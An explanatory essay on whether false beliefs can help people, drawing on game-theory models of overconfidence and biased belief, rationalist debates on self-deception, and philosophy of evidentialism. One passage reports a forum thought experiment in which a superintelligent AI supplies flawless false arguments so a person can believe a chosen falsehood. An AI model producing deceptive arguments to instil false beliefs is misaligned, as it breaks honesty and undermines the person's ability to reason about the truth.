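Confidence might help against rivals as well as with interviewers. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, modelled two individuals who each decide whether to claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, he gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the resource. Each misjudges the other's strength by ε, upwards or downwards with equal probability, and may overrate his own by k. He claims the resource if he thinks he is stronger.

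Suppose a man has a strength of 10, his rival has a strength of 9, and ε is 2. The rival looks like an 11 or a 7. If the man judges his own strength accurately, then half the time he gives up a resource he would have won. If he overrates himself by 2, he thinks he is a 12 and always claims the resource. In general, someone whose k equals ε never walks away from a contest he would win, but he also enters more contests he would lose. Against a rival of 13, who looks like a 15 or an 11, he claims the resource half the time, whereas an accurate man never would.

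Overconfidence helps if the resource is valuable enough. When r is more than 1.5 times c, a population is stable only if everyone in it overrates themselves by ε. When r is less than a third of c, a population in which everyone underrates themselves by ε is stable, because they never enter a contest they would lose. Between these values, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and an unbiased population can also be stable if ε is small. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, overconfidence does best whenever r is more than about 0.7 times c.

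The model's competitors don't respond to each other's confidence. Rivals can't see k, and Johnson and Fowler stress that the model contains no bluffing. The whole benefit comes through the individual's own decision to make a claim, which he does when his strength plus k is greater than his rival's apparent strength. Someone who knew his own strength could make all the same decisions by making a claim whenever his rival looked less than k stronger than him.

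Johnson and Fowler accept that their overconfident individuals behave as if they were weighing risks, and suggest that evolution may have favoured overconfidence as a shortcut. That is possible, but the accurate man's rule looks no harder to follow, since it is the same comparison with k moved to the other side.

In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) found a similar advantage in a simulation of war. Each of fifty states on a grid attacked a neighbour if it thought its chance of winning was better than even. States that overrated their own resources usually came to dominate, even though their rivals always saw their true strength. These overconfident states fought more often, so some won several early wars and grew. They also often attacked the same weak neighbour at the same time.

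In one run, the winning strategy was to overestimate one's resources about fourfold. A state that does this attacks whenever it has more than a quarter of its target's resources, and a state with accurate beliefs could adopt the same rule. Beliefs and rules can also substitute for each other within the simulation, since underconfident states did better when states were willing to attack at worse than even odds.

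The three researchers nevertheless think overconfidence is a better mechanism than aggression, which ignores the odds, or a taste for risk, which they say requires more information. But a state with a lower threshold for attacking still considers the odds, and it needs only the information that overconfident states already use.

In *Overconfidence is universal?*, Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018) criticise drawing conclusions about human nature from Johnson and Fowler's model. Johnson and Fowler suggest that people evolved to be overconfident because the resources they competed for were valuable, but their model also produces underconfidence when the stakes are low. Muthukrishna and colleagues asked students in Japan, Hong Kong and Canada to predict how they would rank on a maths test and on a test of reading emotions from people's eyes. Each student spread ten coins or tokens over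 ten bands of ranks, and those with coins kept any they had put in the right band.

Students' overconfidence varied with the population, the task, the incentives and whether they had already taken the test, and in some conditions they were accurate or underconfident. This variation is hard to explain by a fixed, universal bias and easier to explain by a tendency to adjust confidence to the circumstances, which the model could allow for.

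### A false belief as a commitment

A rival will respond to someone's false belief only if he can tell that she holds it and expects her to act on it. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020) studies what happens when both conditions hold.

Suppose the founder's company has one competitor, and each week both firms decide how many units to make. The price per unit is 12 minus the total number of units, and production costs nothing. If the competitor makes q units, the founder earns most by making (12 − q)/2, and the same formula applies to him. With accurate beliefs, both make 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can earn more by changing only their own output.

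She would earn more if he made less. Suppose she is convinced that he will make nothing, so she makes 6 units. He knows that she thinks this, so he makes 3. The price is then 3, and she earns 18 while he earns 9. Her false belief leaves her 2 better off.

She could get the same gain by changing her goals. If she valued every unit sold at 3 more than the money it brought in, perhaps because she cared about market share, her best output would be (15 − q)/2, and the two firms would again settle at 6 and 3. She could also sign a contract to deliver 6 units a week, with a penalty large enough to deter her from breaking it.

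| The founder's position | Her output | His output | Her profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs and ordinary goals | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| False belief that he will make nothing | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Extra value of 3 on each unit sold | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Binding contract for 6 units | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| The same false belief, but he doesn't know about it | 6 | 4 | 12 |

All three changes work because he expects her to make 6 units. If he doesn't know about her false belief and makes his usual 4, she does worse than she would with an accurate belief.

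A private resolution to make 6 units wouldn't be enough. Once he has settled on 3, she could earn 20.25 by making only 4.5, so he has reason to doubt that she will keep to 6. The false belief removes this temptation because she thinks 6 is her best output. Under the new goal, 6 is her best output, and under the contract she would face a penalty for making less. The founder could start her company just by changing her decision rule, but here a new rule helps only if other people can see that the person following it is bound by it.

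Heller and Winter suggest that people might become bound to a false belief if they read only newspapers that share their politics, follow a religion or ideology passionately, or have a naive or narcissistic personality. These habits and traits sustain the belief and also reveal it to other people.

In a biased-belief equilibrium, each player does what is best given a distorted belief about the other, and neither would do better with a different distortion. Heller and Winter call a player like the founder "strategically stubborn" because her belief about the other never changes. They prove that every game has an equilibrium in which one player is strategically stubborn and the other is fully rational.

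### Why wishful thinking is often stable

Heller and Winter find that when both players hold distorted beliefs, the distortion is usually wishful thinking, with each player overestimating how much the other will do for her.

Suppose two business partners each work harder when the other does, because each one's effort makes the other's more productive. If one partner overestimates how hard the other will work, she works harder herself. He responds by working harder too, which benefits her. Economists call such efforts strategic complements.

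Suppose two neighbours maintain a shared road. Their efforts are strategic substitutes, meaning that the more one does, the less the other needs to do. If one neighbour overestimates how much the other will do, she does less. She benefits again, this time because he has to make up for it by doing more. The founder's game also involves strategic substitutes, because her competitor helps her by limiting his output, and she overestimates how much he will limit it.

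Pessimism is stable in a less common type of game, in which the first player works harder when the second does, but the second works less when the first works harder. The first player can get more effort from the second only by working less herself, and she will work less if she expects little effort from him.

Heller and Winter's equilibria describe where beliefs could settle, but don't show that people's beliefs actually settle there. As indirect support, they cite an experiment that found more cooperation in games with strategic complements than in games with substitutes, as their theory predicts. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) presents a more recent model in which evolution also favours optimism about other people's behaviour, in games where players take turns and later rewards are large.

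False beliefs about the other player make no difference to the outcome if either player has a dominant action, one that is best for him whatever the other does. He will take that action whatever either player believes, so the other player gains nothing from a false belief about him and does best by responding to what he will actually do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. A player who wrongly expects the other to cooperate will still defect, so wishful thinking about the other player doesn't help in such games. Direct change could help, through either an enforceable agreement or a change of goals that made both players care enough about each other.

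### Wrong models that learn

The founder would struggle to keep believing that her competitor makes nothing, because she can see his 3 units on the market every week. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies false beliefs that can survive such evidence. The people in its theory learn from experience, but some start with a wrong model that leaves out the true explanation of what they see.

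In one of their examples, two competing firms know how much each produces but have to learn about demand from prices. Suppose the founder is certain that each extra unit lowers the price by 0.5, when it really lowers it by 1. She uses the prices she sees to estimate the starting price, which is the price if nobody sold anything. When she makes 6 units and her competitor makes 3, the price is 3, so she estimates the starting price as 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.5, although it is really 12.

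Given these two mistakes, her best output is (7.5 − 0.5 × 3)/(2 × 0.5) = 6, which is what she already makes. Apart from random variation, the price each week is what she expects, so she has no evidence that she is wrong. She could find out by making only 5 units, because the price would then rise to 4 instead of the 3.5 she expects.

Her mistake helps her only because someone else responds to it. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications*, He and Libgober prove that when a person's results depend only on her own actions, someone with a correct model does at least as well in the long run as someone with a wrong one. The exception is when she can't tell from experience which explanation is right. For example, someone who always takes the same road to work may never learn that another is faster, even though her model allows for it. Someone who was certain,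 for bad reasons, that the other road was faster might try it and do better.

The advantage can also disappear in games. He and Libgober show that if there is only one possible game and players can't tell who has the wrong model, people with a correct model do at least as well as anyone else. In that case, the competitor can't treat the founder differently from anyone else, so the founder can't profit from his response to her mistake.

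### How a wrong model can beat a fixed belief

Someone with a wrong model can still learn and adapt to circumstances. Suppose demand falls and the true starting price drops from 12 to 8. With accurate beliefs, each firm would make 2.67 units and earn 7.1. If the founder still has the wrong model, she comes to believe that the starting price is 5, makes 4 units and earns 8, because her competitor makes only 2. If she had signed a contract for 6 units, she would earn only 6.

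He and Libgober's main theorem gives conditions under which a wrong model can outperform accurate beliefs only if the model allows learning. In their numerical example, two equally likely situations, A and B, call for different commitments. Players have three actions and don't know in advance which situation they are in. The table shows a player's chance of success against someone with accurate beliefs. For a fixed belief, this chance depends on how the belief leads the player to respond to the third action, so the table gives the highest chance the belief could achieve.

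| | Situation A | Situation B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Fixed belief, responding with action 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Fixed belief, responding with action 2 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Fixed belief, responding with action 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Wrong model that learns | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The player with the successful wrong model has an illusion of control: she thinks her chance of success depends only on what she does. She uses her results to choose between two versions of this illusion. The first makes action 2 look best, with a 0.3 chance of success, and the second makes action 1 look best, with a 0.5 chance. If she acts on the first version in situation B, her opponent's response leaves her with a 0.14 chance. The second version predicts exactly this result for action 2, so she switches to it and starts taking action 1. In each situation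 she ends up with the action that would be most useful to commit to, without knowing that it works because of how her opponent responds.

A wrong model can also do badly when few people hold it and well when many do. Suppose two people each invest 1 or 2 units in a project. Each unit earns a return equal to their total investment, and investing a second unit costs an extra 5.5. Each person earns 2 if both invest 1 unit and 2.5 if both invest 2. If only one invests 2, that person earns 0.5 and the other earns 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so someone with accurate beliefs always invests 1.

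Suppose some people wrongly believe that a fixed loss of 6 reduces the return on each unit. To explain the returns they see, they have to overestimate how much investing together adds. If they are rare, they mostly meet accurate people, invest 2 and earn 0.5. If they are common, they mostly meet each other and both invest 2. The higher returns lead them to overestimate less, so they invest only 1 when they meet someone accurate. They earn about 2.5, and the accurate people earn 2. A false belief about how the game works can therefore produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, which a false belief about the other player can't.

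### Whether a flexible goal or policy could match it

He and Libgober's theorem compares learning under a wrong model with holding a fixed belief. They treat a fixed belief about the game as equivalent to a changed preference, so a fixed change of goals has the same limits as a fixed belief. But goals can also depend on circumstances. If the founder learned the true starting price and placed an extra value on each unit sold, equal to a quarter of that price, she would make 6 units when the starting price was 12 and 4 when it was 8, just as she does with the wrong model. A contract to deliver a number of units equal to half the starting price would have the same effect.

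The same is true of the example with two situations. A person with accurate beliefs could adopt a policy of taking action 2 in situation A and action 1 in situation B. She would need to know which situation she was in, but the theorem assumes that results differ enough between situations for someone with a correct model to tell them apart. So the theorem shows that a fixed goal may not be enough, but not that a false belief is necessary.

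The person with accurate beliefs still has to convince her opponent that she will keep to the policy. In situation B, once he has responded to action 1, she could raise her chance of success from 0.50 to 0.55 by switching to action 3. If he expects her to switch, he will respond differently and she will lose the benefit of the policy. The person with the illusion of control isn't tempted to switch, because she thinks action 3 would give her only a 0.4 chance. To be equally convincing, the person with accurate beliefs needs something her opponent knows will keep her to action 1, such as a contract, a reputation she would lose by switching, or a goal that makes her want to keep to it. Companies can often sign such a contract, but strangers in an argument usually can't, so visible and stubborn conviction may be the easiest way for them to commit.

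## The case for a general policy of accurate belief

Someone can gain from being visibly and stubbornly wrong, as the founder did when her competitor cut his output. Defenders of accurate belief can accept this and still reject false belief as a policy. A person who sets out to believe whatever benefits her has to work out which false beliefs would help, and then get herself to believe them.

In *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that a person can't both choose her biases well and hold them. To choose well, she has to know accurately what each bias would do to her. She would then have to forget this, and forget that she had forgotten it, but people don't control their beliefs in that way. If she stays biased without finding out the effects, she is taking "a blind leap". Yudkowsky's example is a driver who overrates her skill, feels safe and doesn't bother with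 a seat belt. She may be happy for a year and then crash. To judge whether the comfort is worth the danger, she would have to know how well she really drives, and then she would no longer overrate herself.

The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because a person can judge that a bias would help her on average without knowing the truth about her own case. Suppose the founder hasn't yet looked into her next venture, but knows it is equally likely to have a 35% or a 10% chance of success. On the earlier figures, the first kind of venture is worth 5 to her and the second loses her 20. With her 50% threshold, a habit of doubling her estimates would make her start only the first kind, for an average gain of 2.5. A habit of adding 45 percentage points would make her start both, for an average loss of 7.5. She can choose between these habits if she has accurate beliefs about ventures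 in general, even if she has none about her next one.

She would still have to hide the habit from herself. If she knows that she doubles every estimate, she can halve each one, just as the owner of McKay and Dennett's alarm clock subtracts the ten minutes.

### Whether people can do it

A LessWrong writer called Brienne developed a mental habit that worked much like that clock. In *A Dialogue on Doublethink*, she explains that she used to be late for everything. At some point she became able to look at a deadline, believe in an earlier one, and forget the real one. She would see that her flight left at 2:30, and on the day would be surprised to find that she was early for a 2:30 flight rather than late for a 2:00 one. She took about three months to notice the pattern. A few times she nearly stopped waiting for people who weren't due yet, so she began scheduling messages to herself for the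 false time, saying she had ten more minutes.

Brienne later turned against the practice, which makes her claim that it worked more credible. But she doesn't remember how she learned it, so it may never have been the kind of deliberate choice that Yudkowsky thinks is impossible.

Yudkowsky later softened the claim. In *Don't Believe You'll Self-Deceive* (2009), he admitted that he was partly "trying to instill a self-fulfilling prophecy" when he wrote that nobody can believe the sky is green by an act of will. He suggested that people who keep telling themselves they can't get away with self-deception will find it harder to do. The economist Robin Hanson replied that actions can be more or less deliberate, so being unable to deceive oneself in the most deliberate way is little restriction in practice. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only deliberate self-deception, and that anyone who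 stops to wonder whether she could get away with it is already being deliberate. Another commenter, Hal, thought the advice nearly contradicted itself, since the people most at risk of self-deception would have to insist that there is no risk.

Yudkowsky also doubts many reports of success. *No, Really, I've Deceived Myself* (2009) describes a woman, nominally an Orthodox Jew, who had been an atheist at school. She decided to act as if she believed in God, and said she had come to believe. But she kept saying "I believe in God", never "There is a God", and talked only about how the belief helped her. She also told him she believed people were nicer than they really are. *Belief in Self-Deception* recounts that when he asked whether people constantly disappointed her, she hesitated, as if the thought were new. He concluded that she didn't believe in God, but did believe she had deceived herself.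 This is one conversation, reported by someone who disagreed with her, but if he read her correctly, people who say they chose a false belief may be poor judges of whether they hold it.

### False beliefs that need more false beliefs

In 2015 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning and decision-making, accepted that false beliefs can help in principle but thought self-deception was rarely the best option in practice. People who decide to deceive themselves usually remain aware of it on some level. If they succeed, they need further biases to protect the belief. Someone who convinces herself that she is a talented public speaker may gain confidence, but when a listener criticises her speech, she has to explain the criticism away, perhaps by deciding that he is jealous.

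Julia Galef, who co-founded CFAR, described a longer chain of false beliefs in *Scout and Soldier Mindsets (with Julia Galef)* (2021), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview. A man overrates how attractive he is and is surprised that more women don't want to date him. He decides that women are shallow and want only rich men. When people tell him he is wrong about women, he decides that they are just repeating what is socially acceptable. In Pinker's example, the altered thermometer misled a man about his plants but didn't make him distrust his neighbours' thermometers.

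How far a false belief spreads in this way depends on how often the evidence contradicts it and how badly the person wants to keep it. A public speaker gets feedback from every audience, so she will need many excuses to keep a false belief about her speaking. In He and Libgober's example, the founder with the wrong model of demand needs none, because the prices she sees each week fit her model. People sometimes give up a flattering belief when someone challenges it, which prevents further damage. Neither CFAR nor Galef measured how common the long chains are.

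CFAR's alternative is based on the idea that people can reason well without dwelling on unpleasant truths. Someone who has taken a calculated risk can think of herself as having two roles. As chief executive, she weighed the odds and decided to go ahead. As a worker, she now carries out that decision without thinking about the odds. This is much the same as jimmy's advice to wrestlers about attention, and CFAR acknowledges that it won't work for everyone.

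### Whether one exception spoils the rest

Yudkowsky has also claimed that people get the full benefit of truth-seeking only if they refuse every useful false belief, and that those who allow some never find out what they have missed. When a critic asked for scientific evidence, he cited his own hard experience.

Brienne suggests how this could happen. She thinks a person's best protection against error is to notice the slight feeling that something doesn't fit and look into it immediately. If it is sometimes better to suppress that feeling, she has to stop each time to decide whether to do so, and meanwhile the feeling slips away. After Brienne gave up doublethink, she noticed and acted on her confusion several times a day instead of a couple of times a week. One of her first discoveries was that she resented her boyfriend's requests. He had been telling her so for months, and she had sincerely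 denied it. She had never chosen to deceive herself about this, and she concluded that she couldn't have been in control of the rest of her self-deception. She is sometimes late again, but she thinks giving up doublethink was worth it.

Her experience doesn't show that the exceptions were to blame. She gave up doublethink and started watching for confusion at the same time, and the watching alone could explain the increase. She also admits she can't be sure which problems she would otherwise have missed. A fairer test would be to train two groups to notice confusion and have one keep a single harmless falsehood, such as a clock that runs fast.

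In the comments under *A Dialogue on Doublethink*, Nate Soares, who had recently defended chosen false beliefs, replied that many people are "motivation-limited, not accuracy-limited". He had met people who reasoned better than he did but couldn't get themselves to work. Such people might gladly give up a little accuracy for a lot of motivation. Soares understood Brienne to be saying that nobody can make that trade, because allowing even one exception loses most of the benefit of being strict about accuracy, and she confirmed that this was her view.

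*Constant Vigilance* (2014), by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes Hanson's view that people have "a very limited budget of rationality" and must choose which subjects to use it on. Alexander objects that Hanson doesn't explain why rationality should work like a budget. Galef treats it as a habit. On this view, someone who admits that she was wrong about politics gains almost nothing directly, but will find it easier to question her business plan later. Making excuses about politics would make her worse at business. Hanson's view implies instead that her effort over politics leaves her less for the business plan. None of the three offers evidence that would decide between these views.

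The better argument for a strict rule is that people are bad at choosing exceptions. The economist Bryan Caplan proposes that people are "rationally irrational", seeking the truth about as often as it serves them. Galef replies that people overvalue immediate rewards, as they do when they eat too much cake. Feeling right is comforting at once, while the benefits of finding a mistake come later, so people will deceive themselves more often than is good for them.

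Suppose that a well-chosen false belief benefits a person by 1 unit and a badly chosen one harms her by 3. If she can tell them apart, she should make exceptions to the policy of accurate belief for the good ones. Otherwise, exceptions help on average only if more than three-quarters of the ones she would make are good. If half are good, she loses an average of 1 unit per exception and does better with a rule against all of them, even though the rule will sometimes deprive her of a belief that would have helped. Ainslie's dieters avoid making an exception for holidays for the same reason.

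The 3 in this example is an assumption. Yudkowsky and Galef both stress that the harm from false beliefs is hard to foresee, but unseen harm may be small, and benefits can be hard to see too. There is reason to distrust the person's own estimate of the harm, because she wants the comfort and because a belief that later leads her into a bad decision may also stop her from seeing why. But this doesn't show how large the harm is. Galef accordingly claims only that people should seek the truth more often than they do, and says she can't promise that they will benefit every time.

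### Founders who expected to fail

In *The Scout Mindset* (2021), Galef compares a scout, who wants to find out what is there, with a soldier, who defends what he already believes. She argues that people can cope with bad news, motivate themselves and influence others without illusions.

Her best-known examples are founders. Jeff Bezos put Amazon's chance of success at about 30% before he left Wall Street to start it. He thought that 10% of internet startups succeeded, and raised his estimate because he believed he was talented and had a good idea. Elon Musk gave Tesla and SpaceX about a 10% chance each. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* adds the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he had put his chances at 20 to 25%.

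These founders went ahead because they thought success would be worth a great deal and failure would be bearable. Bezos imagined himself at 80, looking back on a failed company, and thought he would be proud of having tried. He used a lower threshold and placed some value on the attempt itself, which are two of the remedies available to the founder with the 50% rule.

Such cases show that founders don't have to be certain of success. They are much weaker evidence about whether certainty helps, because Galef picked people who became famous for succeeding, and we don't hear from those who estimated their odds carefully and then became discouraged. The founders' low estimates weren't necessarily accurate, either. Bezos's estimate of 30% was three times the success rate he started from.

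Weighing the odds against the stakes also only partly solves the problem of motivation. Galef says it helps people when they decide to take a risk or look back on one, but that the next milestone or deadline drives them day to day. The impatient student already knows that an evening's revision is worth the effort, but on Monday she rests anyway. In notes on *The Scout Mindset*, the software researcher Andy Matuschak observes that the chapter on morale mostly argues that people would be better off without the motivation they get from self-deception. That is different from arguing that they can get the same motivation honestly.

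In discussing influence, Galef distinguishes epistemic confidence, which is how sure someone is of a claim, from social confidence, which is how self-assured they seem. Bezos told early investors that there was a 70% chance they would lose their money. Those who did invest recalled his passion, energy and knowledge of the market. Galef concludes that social confidence persuades people and epistemic confidence hardly matters. The Munich interviews support this only in part, because employers there responded to contestants' private confidence as well as to what they said. Some apparent social confidence may therefore come from epistemic confidence.

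Speakers can still choose which of their beliefs to express. Bezos would tell interviewers that nobody could be sure Amazon would succeed, but that he was confident the company was doing everything it could. Galef's interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, recommends that speakers find the nearest statement they fully believe and say it with conviction. A founder who truthfully says "our goal is to be the best in the world" makes almost the same impression as one who says "we're going to be the best in the world".

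As for coping, the psychologists Carol Tavris and Elliot Aronson wrote that people need some self-justification, because otherwise they would torture themselves with regret. Galef denies that people have to choose between the two. She once spent a week telling herself that she didn't need to apologise to a friend. Then she imagined how she would apologise if she had to, found that she could bear it, and saw at once that she should. Alexander finds this part of the book "a little facile" in places, since it often amounts to advising people to have true beliefs and feel good anyway. Galef's evidence is that she has found an honest source of comfort in nearly every case she has come across, which makes it likely that one usually exists. But it doesn't show that a frightened patient could find one the night before an operation, or that it would calm her as well as an illusion would.

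### Why truth matters to people who want something else

All of these writers recommend accuracy as a means to other things. Philosophers have argued about whether that recommendation holds for everyone, whatever they want.

Stich (1991), in *The Fragmentation of Reason*, imagines a genie who offers to change our minds so that we form more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Stich thinks most of us wouldn't be especially tempted once we saw what truth is. He treats a belief as a state of the brain, which is true if the situation it stands for is real. But there are many possible schemes for matching brain states to situations. On ours, the belief that the ancient philosopher Thales drank water is about H₂O, while on a slightly different scheme it would be about either H₂O or some other chemical. Stich calls a belief TRUE*, rather than true, if an alternative scheme matches it to a real situation.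 He thinks we inherited our scheme by historical accident, so he sees no reason to value truth for its own sake. He also thinks some alternative must be more useful, and that we would be better off with a few more TRUE* beliefs and slightly fewer true ones.

Stich would judge a way of forming beliefs by adding up how well it serves everything the person values. Kornblith (1993), in *Epistemic Normativity*, replies that a person needs true beliefs to work out this sum. His example is someone choosing between two toasters. She has to know what each would do and how much she values the results, and then do some arithmetic. If her mind produces whatever beliefs make her happiest, she will believe whatever she is happiest believing about the toasters, and she may buy the one that makes her less happy. Anyone who wants anything therefore has a practical reason to want a mind that produces true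 beliefs. Kornblith doesn't claim that every false belief is a mistake. He says it would be worth believing something against the evidence if doing so could bring about world peace.

McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, objects to Kornblith's assumption that a mind designed to serve our interests would hold mostly false beliefs. Such a mind could be accurate about toasters, oncoming cars and steep drops, and inaccurate about its owner's merits, politics and religion, where a false belief might serve her better. Kornblith's argument shows that she needs many true beliefs, but it doesn't rule out this mixture.

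In *A Luxury of the Understanding*, Hazlett (2013) argues that a mixture of true and false beliefs is often good for us. He concludes that true belief is at most sometimes valuable for the believer's wellbeing. His examples of valuable false beliefs include unrealistic optimism about one's future and overly positive views of one's friends. Kornblith's reply does not rule out these cases, because a person can think too well of her friends and still choose the right toaster. We need psychological evidence to tell whether such illusions make people better off.

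Yudkowsky's argument fills only part of the gap that McGrath found, because it applies only to people who have to set up the selective mind themselves, and Hazlett's optimists grew up that way.

### Beliefs that the holder didn't choose

If Mele is right that people usually deceive themselves unintentionally, an argument against choosing false beliefs applies to few of the false beliefs people hold. It can't show that someone who has always overrated her friends would be better off without the illusion.

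Someone may have to decide whether to examine a belief before she knows what she would find. Brienne imagines a wife who notices unfamiliar perfume on her husband's collar and could either investigate or get on with her day. Yudkowsky would tell her to listen to her doubts, but his claim that it is too late for self-deception once she knows the truth doesn't apply, because she doesn't know it yet. The impatient student was in the same position, and she did better by refusing a test of her ability. Whether the wife should investigate depends on how much her other decisions rely on her husband being faithful. They rely on it heavily if she is thinking of having a child with him.

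The argument also doesn't cover falsehoods that one person gives to another. A parent can know the truth, judge that a false belief would help, and pass it on to a child who doesn't have to forget the truth first. *On self-deception*, a forum reply to Yudkowsky, extends this to adults who want to deceive themselves. In its thought experiment, a person asks a superintelligent AI for false arguments so good that nobody could find the error in them. She chooses the falsehood but needs the AI's help to believe it.

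Defenders of accuracy need other objections here. The teacher who tells a struggling pupil that she is gifted at mathematics can't foresee every decision the pupil will base on that, such as which university course to take, and won't be there to correct it. The pupil may also stop trusting the teacher if she finds out. Yudkowsky objects, as summarised in *The second book of rationality* (2018), that people defend such lies by comparing them with doing nothing. He advises spending five minutes by the clock looking for a third option, and suggests giving children science fiction novels instead of Santa Claus. The teacher could set problems just within the pupil's reach and make them harder as she improves. Solving them would give the pupil real evidence that she can learn mathematics.

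## Practical reasons for belief, and acting as if something were true

Defenders of accuracy mostly warn about hidden harms, but sometimes the benefit of a false belief is large and easy to see. Rinard (2015), in *Against the New Evidentialists*, imagines a patient with a dangerous illness who has about a 20% chance of recovering if she believes that she will survive, and about a 5% chance if she doesn't. Believing makes her four times as likely to live, but the evidence never supports the belief, because she will probably die either way.

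Philosophers disagree about whether this gives her a reason to believe it. Evidentialists hold that only evidence that something is true can be a reason to believe it. Pragmatists hold that the benefits of a belief can also be reasons to hold it.

### Pascal's advice and Williams's argument

The patient may agree that the belief would help her and still be unable to form it. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal addressed this problem in the *Pensées*. He argued that an unbeliever should bet on God's existence, because he stakes one finite life on a chance of infinite happiness, and that is worth doing at any finite odds. Pascal's imagined unbeliever accepts this but replies that he is made in such a way that he can't believe. Pascal answers that his passions are holding him back, so more proofs won't help, and advises him to copy people who once had the same trouble. They acted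 as if they already believed, by taking holy water and having masses said, and came to believe.

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that nobody could believe something just by deciding to, an argument Hieronymi (2004) examines in *Controlling Attitudes*. People can't blush at will, but they can easily imagine being able to. Williams thought belief was different because beliefs "aim at truth". If the patient could believe at will that she will survive, she could do so whether or not it was true. She would then have to treat the belief as her view of what will happen, while knowing she had formed it regardless of what will happen.

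Jonathan Bennett replied with an imaginary community, the Credamites, who can believe things at will but then forget that they did. They do it only when they already have some evidence for the belief, and only if the forgetting wouldn't upset too many of their other beliefs. A Credamite who later hears how he got a belief either rejects the story or loses the belief. Hieronymi accepts that this example defeats Williams's argument as he stated it. With her false deadlines, Brienne seems to have come close to doing what the Credamites do.

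Hieronymi defends Williams's conclusion in another way. To believe something is to have settled for oneself whether it is true. If the patient finds the evidence for her recovery convincing, she already believes she will recover. If she is convinced only that the belief would help her, she has settled a different question, whether the belief would be good to have. She may then take steps to acquire it, as Pascal advised, but she doesn't yet believe she will recover.

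One proposed exception is a belief that makes itself true. Rik Peels argues that someone could acquire such a belief at will without disregarding the truth, but *Believing at will is possible”−or is it?* concludes that his argument fails. The exception wouldn't help this patient anyway, since she would still have an 80% chance of dying even if she believed that she would survive.

### What each side tells the patient

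In *Rationality and Reasons* (2001), Parfit describes reasons as facts that count in favour of a belief, a desire or an act, and distinguishes reasons that come from the object of an attitude from reasons that come from having it. In *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005), Hieronymi objects that "counting in favour" is too loose, because an extra 15 percentage points in the patient's chance of survival obviously count in favour of believing she will survive. Hieronymi instead defines a reason as a consideration that bears on a question. The 15 points bear on whether the patient should get herself to believe, perhaps by taking a pill that causes the belief. They don't show that she will survive, so they are the wrong kind of reason for believing it.

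Hieronymi finds the same division in intentions. A government may have good reason to intend to retaliate against an attack, because the intention deters attackers, even if it has no good reason to retaliate. This helps evidentialists answer the charge that they make a special rule for belief, a charge Singh also rejects in *Evidentialism Doesn't Make an Exception for Belief*.

Rinard argues in *No Exception for Belief* (2017) that beliefs should be judged by the same standard as actions. If wearing a raincoat is rational when it has the highest expected value, then believing something should be rational under the same condition. Evidence still matters on this view, because true beliefs are usually useful. If a friend says he will collect you from the airport in a white Toyota, you have a reason to believe him, because you need to find the car. But Rinard thinks evidence gives no reason by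 itself. If a true belief about some subject would benefit nobody, and you weren't even curious about it, evidence would give you no reason to believe anything about it.

Nishi Shah and Thomas Kelly, both evidentialists, argue that benefits can't be reasons for belief because they don't affect belief in the right way. Shah thinks a reason must be able to lead a person directly to what it is a reason for. Kelly thinks that if she stops accepting the reason, she should immediately give up what it supported. The benefits of hope fail both tests. A patient doesn't become hopeful as soon as she learns that hope helps, and she wouldn't lose hope immediately if she later learned that it didn't.

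Rinard replies that these tests rule out too much. Having warm feet is a reason to wear wool socks, but a hiker who sees this still has to open a drawer and put them on. If her feet later get too hot, she goes on wearing the socks until she can stop and change. Shah could say that warm feet are really a reason to intend to wear the socks. But benefits don't lead directly to intentions either, as Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle illustrates. Someone will receive a fortune if she intends today to drink a toxin tomorrow that would make her ill for a few hours, whether or not she then drinks it. She knows that by tomorrow she will have no reason to drink, so thinking about the money isn't enough to make her intend to. Shah accepts that the money is no reason for the intention. Rinard claims only to have restored a stalemate.

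Some pragmatists add that a benefit can affect belief by changing how a person responds to evidence. If the patient badly wants to live, an encouraging scan may convince her more than it otherwise would. This is psychologically plausible, since the women in Kunda's caffeine experiment also seem to have judged evidence by what they wanted to be true. But an evidentialist will say this shows only that benefits can bias people, which both sides accept.

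If the patient could take a pill that made her believe she would survive and did no other harm, both sides would tell her to take it. Kelly and Shah would add that she shouldn't hold the resulting belief. Rinard objects in *Equal Treatment for Belief* that she can't take the pill without forming the belief, yet if she ought to do each of two things, it seems that she ought to do both. Some philosophers reject that principle and think that someone who has promised Anna to go to a party, and promised Lisa to stay away, ought to keep each promise. Rinard thinks he should break whichever promise it is better to break.

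Other evidentialists say that she should only try to believe, and trying doesn't guarantee success. Rinard tests this with two mine captains, each trapped with hundreds of miners. A billionaire will rescue the people in a mine only if its captain believes that the number of stars is even. Both captains try to believe it. Captain Merriweather succeeds and saves his team, but Captain Bellwether fails and his team dies. Rinard thinks the evidentialist view gets this case backwards, because it implies that Bellwether did everything he should, by trying to believe and then not believing, while Merriweather ended up with a belief he shouldn't have.

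The example makes it hard to claim that Merriweather did anything wrong. But an evidentialist can say that his belief was at fault, not his conduct, just as a forged passport is still forged even if it saves a refugee's life.

| Question about the patient | Evidentialist | Pragmatist |
|---|---|---|
| Does her evidence show that she will survive? | No | No |
| Should she take the harmless pill? | Yes | Yes |
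| Should she then hold the belief? | No | Yes |
| If she tries to believe and fails, has she failed to do something she should? | No | Yes |

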